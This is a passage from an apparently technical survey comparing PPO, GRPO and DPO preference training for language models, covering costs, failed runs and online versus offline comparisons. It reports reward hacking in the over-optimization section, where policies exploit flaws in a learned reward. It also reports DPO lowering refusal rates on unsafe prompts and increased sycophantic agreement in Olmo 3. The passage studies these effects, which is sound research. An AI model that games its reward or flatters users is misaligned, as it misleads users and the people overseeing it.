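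(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 26² / 368 ≈ 1.8

The effective sample size of eight responses is then less than two. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts noisier updates. Their method makes smaller updates when it is low, and stayed stable with responses up to 128 steps old. COPC also corrects the advantage estimates, which go stale as well. It remained stable on a search task where most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training, and its benefits persisted when responses were 64 steps old.

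*Stale but Stable* (2026) traces part of the instability to PPO's fixed limit on how far a token's probability can move, and tightens that limit as responses get older. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that long responses are more likely to be out of date by the time they are finished, so discarding the oldest responses instead may remove too many of the harder problems. A strict age limit can also leave GPUs idle again.

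The trade-off may be avoidable. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) generates responses and trains at the same time but uses only responses from the current policy, and reports substantial speedups with similar results. Stale responses may even be useful. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a method that reuses earlier responses by design, much as PEBBLE reuses a robot's experience. The method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples. Most of these experiments use tasks such as mathematics, programming and search, so it is less clear how much staleness is tolerable when training on a human-preference reward.

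### Tuning and failed runs

Each stage has its own settings to tune. For imitation, Ouyang and colleagues tried seven learning rates on each of the smaller models and five on the largest. They ran further searches for the models that PPO started from, and tried a range of values for the penalty and for the amount of pretraining text. The reward model wasn't very sensitive to its learning rate, but it quickly overfitted when trained on the comparisons more than once.

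Li and colleagues recorded failures among 74 of their runs that had lasted at least 60 steps. They counted a run as failed if the policy's choice of tokens became far less varied or far more random than at the start. When they updated the models several times on each batch, 23 of 29 runs failed. With one update per batch, 8 of 45 failed, and none of the 25 runs with 1,024 responses per batch did.

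The single update may not be what fixed the problem, because the runs also differed in their starting policies, length limits and rewards. InstructGPT trained successfully with eight updates on each batch of 512 responses, though its responses were shorter and it was penalized for moving away from its starting model. Li and colleagues' rule may therefore apply mainly to long mathematical reasoning.

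Small errors can also sharply reduce a model's performance. While preparing the starting model, Li and colleagues found that the standard code for formatting conversations silently deleted the reasoning from the training examples. The model then solved only 5% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 20% to 25% after they fixed the code.

### Reward over-optimization

PPO for language models usually keeps the reward model frozen, as did the Atari runs in which Ibarz and colleagues saw reward hacking. This risks reward over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the predicted score after the responses have stopped improving or begun to get worse.

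InstructGPT's reward model predicted its labellers' choices 72% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. But this accuracy applies to the kinds of responses people had already compared, and PPO searches for responses with unusually high scores. A penalty for straying from the original model limits that search and, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), prevents the policy from producing gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward.

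A subtler flaw is that InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned to favour hedging.

Li and colleagues measured a more severe case when they used the value model's raw prediction as the reward. The prediction was lower for longer responses, even among equally correct responses to the same problem. Within 100 steps, the policy's responses became 73% shorter. The gap between the policy's average predicted score and its true success rate rose from 0.19 to 0.70, while its success rate on separate test problems fell by 17 percentage points.

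They then tried to correct for length. The table shows success rates on AIME, where the starting policy scored 21.2%:

| Reward | Change in response length | Best result | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score, no correction | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Predicted score, strongest correction | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Corrected score, rounded to 0 or 1 | −2% to −7% | 25.7% | 21.2% |
| Checked answers | About 0% | 25.0% | 21.7% |

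The third row averages three runs, and each of the others is a single run. The test has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little. In the second row, the policy first improved more than it did with checked answers, then fell below its starting point. By the end, it stated its answer 68 times per response, up from about twice. Rounding the score removed the incentive to keep raising it, but the policy also no longer reached the best result.

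These runs had no penalty for straying from the starting model, and the learned score predicted correctness instead of human preference. They still show why a rising score isn't enough to decide when to stop training. Li and colleagues could detect the decline by testing the policy every ten steps on problems with known answers. Helpfulness and tone can't be checked this way, so people have to judge the responses, as they did for InstructGPT.

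Collecting new comparisons from the current policy and refitting the reward model would also help, as it did in the Atari experiments. Ouyang and colleagues note that the second and third stages can be repeated this way, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained with PPO.

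## Direct preference optimization for language models

Training InstructGPT with PPO used 256,000 fresh responses, because the model has to generate responses during training to learn which ones score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) how to train a model for the same objective using only a fixed set of preference labels. DPO is the single-step version of contrastive preference learning.

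### Deriving the loss

PPO maximizes the average, over the policy's responses, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The policy that does this best has a known formula:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each response starts with its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for the reward gives

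r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective shows why π\* is the best policy. What remains is

β log Z(x) − β × (KL divergence between π and π\*)

The policy has no influence on Z(x), so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which means π = π\*.

The formula is useless for computing π\* directly, because Z(x) adds up more responses than any computer could list. But a preference label compares two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the logistic formula uses only the difference between them, so the term cancels. Each response's score in the formula is then

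s(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

DPO trains π so that these scores fit the labels, using the usual cross-entropy loss. The score s is called the implicit reward because the policy and the reference model together serve as a reward model.

A prompt with only three possible responses shows the cancellation. Here β is 1:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
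| A | 0 | 50% | 21% | −0.84 |
| B | 1 | 40% | 47% | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 10% | 32% | 1.16 |

Log Z is 0.84, so every implicit reward is 0.84 lower than the true one. The gaps between responses are still exactly 1, and the labels depend only on those gaps.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be written in this form by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. This changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so using this form excludes none of either. In practice, though, a dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the loss directly constrains the policy only on those.

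### What an update does

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the formula gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being the preferred one. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by the probability the formula gives to the wrong ranking. This weight is 0.05 if the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and 0.95 if it is 3 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

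"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. DPO achieved this with hardly any tuning of its β parameter.

### What the training still needs

DPO has no reward model, no value model and no generation during training. It still needs a reference model and a dataset in which each example contains a prompt, two responses and a label. By the same count as before, the memory for a model with 7 billion parameters is:

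| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 252 GB |
| GRPO | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| DPO, reference scores computed in advance | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |

The setup in the last row is possible because neither the reference model nor the responses change. Developers can compute the reference model's log-probability for each response in a single pass over the dataset, then remove the model from memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists this among the ways to save memory with DPO. For 260,000 pairs, the stored scores take up about 2 megabytes. Developers who train several times on the same pairs, for example to compare learning rates, also avoid repeating the pass.

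These totals leave out activations, and DPO processes two responses for every label. DPO takes about eight operations per parameter per token, six to update the policy and two for the reference model. PPO takes about 20 and GRPO about 12.

Somebody still has to write the responses, but only once, and any model can do it.

### Preferred responses can become less likely

The loss depends on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 and that of the rejected one by 40. The implicit rewards are −1 and −4, the predicted preference is 95%, and the loss is close to zero. Yet the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred response. (For a response of 200 tokens, this means making each token only about 5% less likely.)

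Direct preference optimization can lower the probability of the preferred response, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses. In their experiments, it sometimes moved to responses with the opposite meaning, even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

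The cause is how a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each token in the vocabulary also has a list. The more closely a token's list matches the text's, the more likely the token is. Training moves the text's list in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

In a toy version with one number per token, "Yes" is 2, "No" is −2 and "Never" is −3. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the text's number by −2 − (−3) = +1, which is towards "Yes":

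| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | 13% |
| Never | 5% | 0.3% |
| Yes | 10% | 86% |

The update increased the likelihood of "No" relative to "Never" from 17 times to 46 times, as the loss is designed to do. What the two words have in common cancelled out, and the small remaining difference happened to favour "Yes".

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate fell instead of rising, from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

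They predict which pairs will cause trouble with a score based on the model's internal representations. If h⁺ is the sum of the representations along the preferred response and h⁻ the sum along the rejected one, the score is

h⁺ · h⁻ − h⁺ · h⁺

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. On general preference data, ranking groups of response pairs by this score exactly matched their ranking by how much probability the preferred responses lost, while ranking them by the number of edits between the two texts did not. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset.

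On the refusal data, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more made the rate fall again. This filtering takes little computation, but here it meant discarding at least 85% of the labels. Adding an imitation term, which directly rewards the model for making preferred responses likely, also prevented the fall and kept all the labels, but it raised refusals by less.

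*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both preferred and rejected responses became much less likely on test data too, and also attributes this to pairs that are too similar. Razin and colleagues point out that displacement is probably often harmless in ordinary use, since DPO has improved many models at following instructions. Displacement is most dangerous where a small change in wording reverses the meaning.

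### Responses grow longer

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so length affects its size. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the log-probability of a 100-token response rises by about 1 and that of a 600-token response by about 6. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are about 0.1 and 0.6. When the preferred response is longer, the model can therefore fit the label with small changes spread over many tokens, regardless of the quality of the text.

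*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds this correlation between length and implicit reward in the mathematics of the loss. A modified loss that weakens it outperformed DPO with responses 10% to 40% shorter. At those rates, a 500-token answer from a DPO model would shrink to 300 to 450 tokens, saving whoever runs the model money on every query. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length penalty to training. Their models' win rates were up to 20% better after controlling for length.

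Much of the bias toward longer responses comes from the data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo language models, which makes the problem easy to see. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that in a fifth of the pairs in one large part of their data, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one.

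They use a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. With their β of 5, a 1% gain per token is worth 0.05 at any length. Even so, they removed pairs of chat responses that differed by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model did worse on mathematics tests, where long answers help, but the team almost always preferred it when they tried it out. It also ended up better after reinforcement learning. They suspect this is because that stage capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model makes better use of that space.

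### Pairs have to suit the model

DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset. If the model would never write anything like them, labelling them may do little to change what it does write, much as PEBBLE's robots learned little from labels on behaviour they had abandoned. Rafailov and colleagues therefore recommend using the model that wrote the responses as the reference model. When that model is unavailable, they first train a substitute to imitate the preferred responses. They had to do this for a set of 170,000 dialogues written by an unknown model, which added a training run. Developers can also have the current model write new pairs, but this requires generating text again.

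The refusal experiment shows that generating the pairs with the model itself is not always better. Llama's own responses were too similar to each other, while a set of human-labelled responses from many different models caused no displacement.

Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem when they updated the data pipeline from Olmo 2. They used stronger models to write the responses and a stronger model, GPT-4.1, to judge them, and got no improvement. Their explanation is that all the responses were now good, so the pairs had too little contrast. Making the rejected responses worse helped:

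| Preference data for a 7-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Stronger writers and judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst response | 57.4 |
| Large model's response over small model's | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two kinds | 60.4 |

The sixth row uses delta learning, which needs no judge. Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, writes the preferred response, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters writes the rejected one. The label is an assumption that the larger model did better.

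This method doesn't always work as well. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used the same two Qwen3 models to make preference pairs for two smaller models that could already follow instructions. The average score rose by only 0.2 points for Qwen2-1.5B and 0.3 for Gemma2-2B, while Olmo 2's preference data, which draws on many models, raised it by 3.2 and 3.8. The tests differ from Ai2's, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable, but the two kinds of data rank in the opposite order. The paper rules out a poor match between dataset and model as the reason. A developer therefore can't tell from someone else's results which pairs will work and has to try several kinds.

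### Doing without the reference model

SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the reference model and uses only the policy's own log-probabilities, training the policy to favor the preferred response by a fixed margin. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, note that this takes less computation but leaves only β and the margin to keep the policy from drifting away from its starting point. For a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO saves the same 14 GB as computing the reference scores in advance. It also skips the single pass needed to compute those scores, but adds one more setting to tune.

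MMPO keeps the reference scores but is designed to need less tuning. On four models with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters, its results changed less with β than those of DPO or SimPO.

### DPO in the Olmo 3 recipe

Olmo 3 goes through imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same three stages in Tülu 3, another open recipe. The rewards in the last stage come mainly from programs that check answers, and a language model judges open-ended chat.

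The two main versions of Olmo 3 are Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. The DPO stage used 150,000 preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Think model, 200,000 for the 32-billion-parameter Think model and 260,000 for the smaller Instruct model. All the Think pairs came from delta learning. Of the Instruct pairs, 125,000 came from delta learning, GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 were conversations of several turns.

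Ettinger and colleagues give enough detail to estimate what each stage cost for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. The last column uses their price of $2 per hour for an H100 graphics card:

| Stage | Cards | Time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, each of four runs | 256 | 36 hours | 9,200 | $18,000 |
| DPO, each run | 64 | At most 18 hours | At most 1,150 | At most $2,300 |
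| Reinforcement learning, first release | 224 | About 5 days | 27,000 | $54,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, extension | 224 | 21 days | 113,000 | $226,000 |

A DPO run therefore cost less than a twentieth of the first reinforcement learning run, and less than 0.1% of the $2.75 million for the whole model. The 18 hours cover a full set of runs with different learning rates, though cluster failures spread the work over several days. Of the 224 cards used for reinforcement learning, 160 were used only to generate responses.

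The DPO figure excludes the computation for generating the response pairs. At two operations per parameter per token, and with responses of equal length, generating them takes about an eighth as many operations as one DPO run. It probably takes a larger share of the time, because generation uses graphics cards less efficiently than training does.

The team also tested what each stage contributed to the 7-billion-parameter Think model. These are single runs, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning:

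| Stages after imitation | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone raised the average more than reinforcement learning alone did, but it made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning more than made up for that loss. The gain from DPO doesn't come from copying a better model. Training an earlier version to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised it to 72.9.

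As the number of preference pairs grew, scores on a chat test and a logic test levelled off or fell after around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics test were still rising. Ettinger and colleagues therefore treat the size of the dataset as a setting to tune, along with the learning rate and, for Instruct, the limit on length differences. They also compared nine hand-made mixtures of prompts. Intuition was a poor guide to choosing a mixture, since adding more programming prompts made the model worse at programming. Finding good settings takes many runs, although each run takes little compute.

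Tests of ability can miss changes in other behaviour. According to the paper on sycophantic agreement, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went along with users when it shouldn't have more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it, and reinforcement learning did not bring the rate back down. Training on delta-learning pairs alone produced more of this behaviour than training on GPT-judged pairs alone. As the paper's title suggests, the pairs don't have to be about agreeing with anyone, so removing flattering responses from the data might not prevent the behaviour.

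Ettinger and colleagues write that most recent efforts to build reasoning models have skipped preference training, such as DPO, because developers saw it as a way to match people's tastes rather than improve ability. Ai2's RL-Zero models also skip DPO, along with the imitation stage, and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. But Ai2 made them for studying reinforcement learning and kept DPO in the models it built for general use.

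## Experiments comparing online training with direct optimization

In the Olmo 3 recipe, DPO used far less compute than reinforcement learning, but the two stages used different data and rewards. Comparing them therefore doesn't show what online training adds when both methods learn from the same preference labels. Several teams have tested this since 2024.

### PPO and DPO on chat, safety and programming

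In early 2024, companies were using PPO for products such as ChatGPT, while models trained with DPO often did best on academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this discrepancy. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and the model is trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The trained model then becomes the reference model for the next round.

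One test used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons of chatbot responses. A separate reward model, which took no part in training, scored the results:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

In GPT-4's comparisons of responses to 100 prompts, PPO won 42, DPO won 30, and 28 were ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human evaluators also favoured PPO over DPO, by 45% to 29%. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, 38% to 33%.

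On a safety dataset, DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. The reference model had been trained on quite different text. Training it to imitate safe responses before applying DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but its responses were less helpful than PPO's.

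The largest differences were in programming. These are the percentages of problems that CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, solved:

| Method | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 22.4% |

These results provide little evidence about learning from preferences, because PPO's reward came from running the code on test cases. The team also put more work into PPO. Its first version solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than the model it started from. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. The team trained PPO for 16 passes over the programming prompts and kept the best checkpoint. They trained DPO for one pass because it was making the model worse.

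Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO, and changing β made little difference. But DPO's score of zero on CodeContest, where the model wrote many meaningless snippets, looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the method. Tuning is a less likely explanation for the chat result, since even the first version of PPO scored 0.706. The paper doesn't report how much compute either method used.

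### Separating the effects of data, reward model and algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tuned both methods and gave them exactly the same labels. They started from TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and used up to 60,908 pairs from each of five datasets. PPO's reward model learned from these pairs, and the policy then wrote new responses to the same prompts. The scores below average six areas, such as reasoning, coding and safety:

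| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The starting model scored 56.8. PPO scored higher than DPO with every training dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5).

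The dataset mattered more than the algorithm. Switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 3.2 points, and DPO with UltraFeedback beat PPO with any of the other datasets. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model that rates several qualities of each response separately.

Better reward models improved PPO less than expected. When the team used reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, one with 70 billion parameters improved the average score by 10.3 points and one with 13 billion by 5.8. But using the larger one in PPO raised the final score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly through better results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained on four times as many labels, did best on a standard test of reward models but led to a slightly worse policy, which scored 61.6.

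PPO can also learn from prompts that have no labelled responses. PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62% with a large reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set. Adding mathematics and programming prompts to the general mixture did not improve the overall average.

PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus about ten hours to train the reward model. DPO took nine hours, about a ninth of that total. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's time, compared with 31% in the runs that Li and colleagues timed. One reason is that the policy generated only 64 at a time. Generating 512 at a time cut a run from 60 hours to 12, but the score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0.

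The 60-hour run used the same settings as the PPO run that scored 62.2 in the main comparison. Two runs with the same setup can therefore differ by half a point, and PPO's lead on two of the five datasets was smaller than that. However, Ivison and colleagues report that the average difference is statistically significant.

A repeat of the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same settings, gave scores of 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO. PPO scored 65.8 with the larger reward model. One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better, which contradicts these scores. Adding the mathematics and programming prompts to the setup with the larger reward model reduced PPO's score to 58.9, below the starting model's 61.3.

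*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites this work as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. The scores don't really support that, since PPO's lead was as large on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, as on any other.

### Reward models and fresh responses

PPO trains on fresh responses and scores them with a separate reward model, but a method can do either without the other. Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy, and DPO can train on fresh responses that people label directly.

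Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios of the two responses instead of widening it indefinitely. A model with 11 billion parameters relabelled four public datasets in place of human labellers. Offline training used these pairs directly. In online training, the policy wrote two new responses to each prompt, and a smaller preference model, trained on the same labels, picked the better one.

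The researchers compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Online training generally did better at the same distance, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was clear for summaries and helpfulness but smaller on the other two datasets. Tuning can't explain the advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and kept one fixed set for online training. But the two methods used different amounts of computing. In 4,000 steps with 32 prompts each, online training generated 256,000 responses, while offline training generated none.

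The online version also had a preference model, so this comparison alone doesn't show that fresh responses were responsible. To help separate the two effects, Tang and colleagues saved every response pair and the preference model's labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new copy of the starting model on them. Although this copy learned from the same data, it usually did little better than ordinary offline training. It apparently matters that a policy is trained on responses it is currently likely to write.

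Slight shuffling did not hurt performance, so the responses don't have to come from the latest policy. On the Chatbot Arena data, even full shuffling performed nearly as well as online training.

Training the starting model on pairs of responses written by the finished online policy barely improved it, even though those responses were much better than anything the starting model could write. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model improved it more.

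### The cost of running DPO on new pairs

DPO can also train on fresh responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a range of training setups that differ in s, the number of training steps between updates to the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online when s = 1, because every response comes from the latest policy, and semi-online when s is larger. Iterative DPO usually updates the generating model even less often.

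Roitman counts three models for online DPO, one more than for the offline version. With 7 billion parameters each, they need 140 GB of memory in total, the same as GRPO.

The number of operations depends on how many responses the policy writes for each pair. The table uses the same approximations as before, with equally long responses and models of equal size. The figures are operations per parameter, for each token of response length:

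| Task | Offline DPO | Online, two responses | Online, best and worst of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing responses | – | 4 | 50 |
| Scoring them | – | 4 | 50 |
| Training on one pair | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 116 |

With two responses, online DPO takes only 50% more operations than offline DPO, and PPO would take 40 operations. The difference in time is probably larger, because generation is slow.

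Online DPO needs a new label for each new pair if people judge the pairs, but none if a reward model trained on the existing labels does. Labeling the 128,000 pairs in a run the size of Tang and colleagues' would take about 170 hours at the rate Ibarz and colleagues counted for Atari clips, and reading two responses may well take longer than watching two clips. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* that developers typically collect preferences in fixed batches and use them to train a reward model, which then guides online learning.

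Choosing which new pairs to label might reduce the cost. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares selection methods for online DPO under a fixed budget for labels and training. Random selection is a strong baseline in this comparison, as it was in the Atari experiments.

A cheaper option is to generate one batch of responses from the starting model, label them all, and then train offline. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) takes this approach because online methods often need a judge throughout training, which can greatly increase computing and labelling costs. *OffSeeker* (2026) does much the same for research agents. The agent attempts each task several times, a language model scores the attempts, and each of the two best is paired with each of the two worst. This gives four pairs per task, so the dataset's roughly 21,000 pairs cover about 5,000 tasks.

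### Comparisons with equal labels

The most tightly controlled language-model comparison comes from Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO for both the offline and online versions. Both started from the same model and used the same human labels, settings and number of training steps. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same labels picked the best and worst as a new pair.

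With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline version's. The difference stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the labels. The offline version was a strong baseline because they had tuned it until it scored well above earlier published results for DPO. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

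By the estimate above, online training on one of these pairs takes about seven times as many operations as offline training, and the reward model needs training too. The experiment therefore shows what extra computing can achieve with the same labels, but not which method is better when both use the same amount of computing.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on a model that predicts protein structures, giving each the same number of evaluations. It measures performance by TM-score, which is 1 when a predicted structure matches the real one exactly. With 100 evaluations, the two versions did about equally well. With 1,000, the online version reached 0.708, while the offline version, which used all its evaluations on a fixed dataset, stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every number of evaluations tested. The results are averages of five runs on a single protein,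 so it is unclear how far they apply to language models.

Both papers strengthen the evidence for fresh responses. Neither one favours PPO in particular, because the online versions used DPO's own loss.

### Why online training can help

It may not be obvious why online training helps, since the reward model learns only from the existing labels and its scores for new responses add no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a reward model and DPO lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, one of which is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards. The advantage of online training must therefore arise because real training does not meet these conditions in some way.

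One explanation is coverage, or how much of a model's possible output appears in the preference data. Like contrastive preference learning, DPO can fit the labels perfectly with a policy that mostly writes responses nobody has compared. Xu and colleagues show that these can even include responses the reference model would never write, which PPO rules out by penalizing departures from the reference model.

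If coverage is the problem, DPO's performance should drop more than PPO's when the reference model and the data don't match. Xu and colleagues tested this on APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the reference model with one that had not been trained to imitate solutions, DPO's average success rate fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

Coverage should also explain the difference between online and offline training in general, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, offline training had the same coverage as online training and still did worse on most datasets. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a penalty like PPO's to DPO did not fully close the gap. But coverage may matter more for larger models. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters,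 training on the shuffled data came closer to matching the performance of online training on two of three tasks.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging an output is simpler to learn than generating one. Judging a delivery van's route may only require checking that the van arrives without hitting anything, whereas a driver has to know the right move at every position. Similarly, a reward model may learn a simple rule for good summaries from relatively few labels, and online training then finds a policy that follows it. DPO's implicit reward consists of token probabilities, so DPO has to learn to generate directly from the labels.

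If this explanation is right, a small reward model should be good enough. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. A separate reward model should also predict unseen labels better than DPO's implicit reward does, and it did.

A third prediction is that online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as generating. The team tried two such tasks:

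- Two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Here a round of online DPO improved the offline model's win rate by about one point at most.
- Summaries scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. A judge has to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement.

The two-word result also fits the coverage explanation, because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries to cover. The ROUGE-L result is more persuasive, since that task doesn't rely on shortening the summaries.

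Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea that a simpler judge explains the whole gap. When the starting model wrote all the labelled pairs and GPT-4o labelled them, a round of online DPO from the starting model only matched offline DPO. If a simpler judge were all that mattered, the reward model should still have given online DPO an advantage. This suggests that part of the original gap arose because other models had written many of the labelled summaries. However, another round of online DPO, starting from the offline model, still improved the results.

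The researchers also tested whether extra samples simply make training easier. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rate hardly changed.

Tang and colleagues found another sign that judging and generating are different skills. Offline policies predicted the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the original pairs and online policies in less than half, but the online policies wrote better responses. So a developer who checks only how well a DPO model fits its labels could easily choose the wrong checkpoint.

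Each of these explanations may hold for different tasks. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a theoretical case in which online DPO beats both offline DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the latter two do equally well. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need more planning, such as long conversations and work by agents. Fresh attempts also cost the most on these tasks, which is why *OffSeeker* avoids such attempts.

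### When direct methods are the better choice

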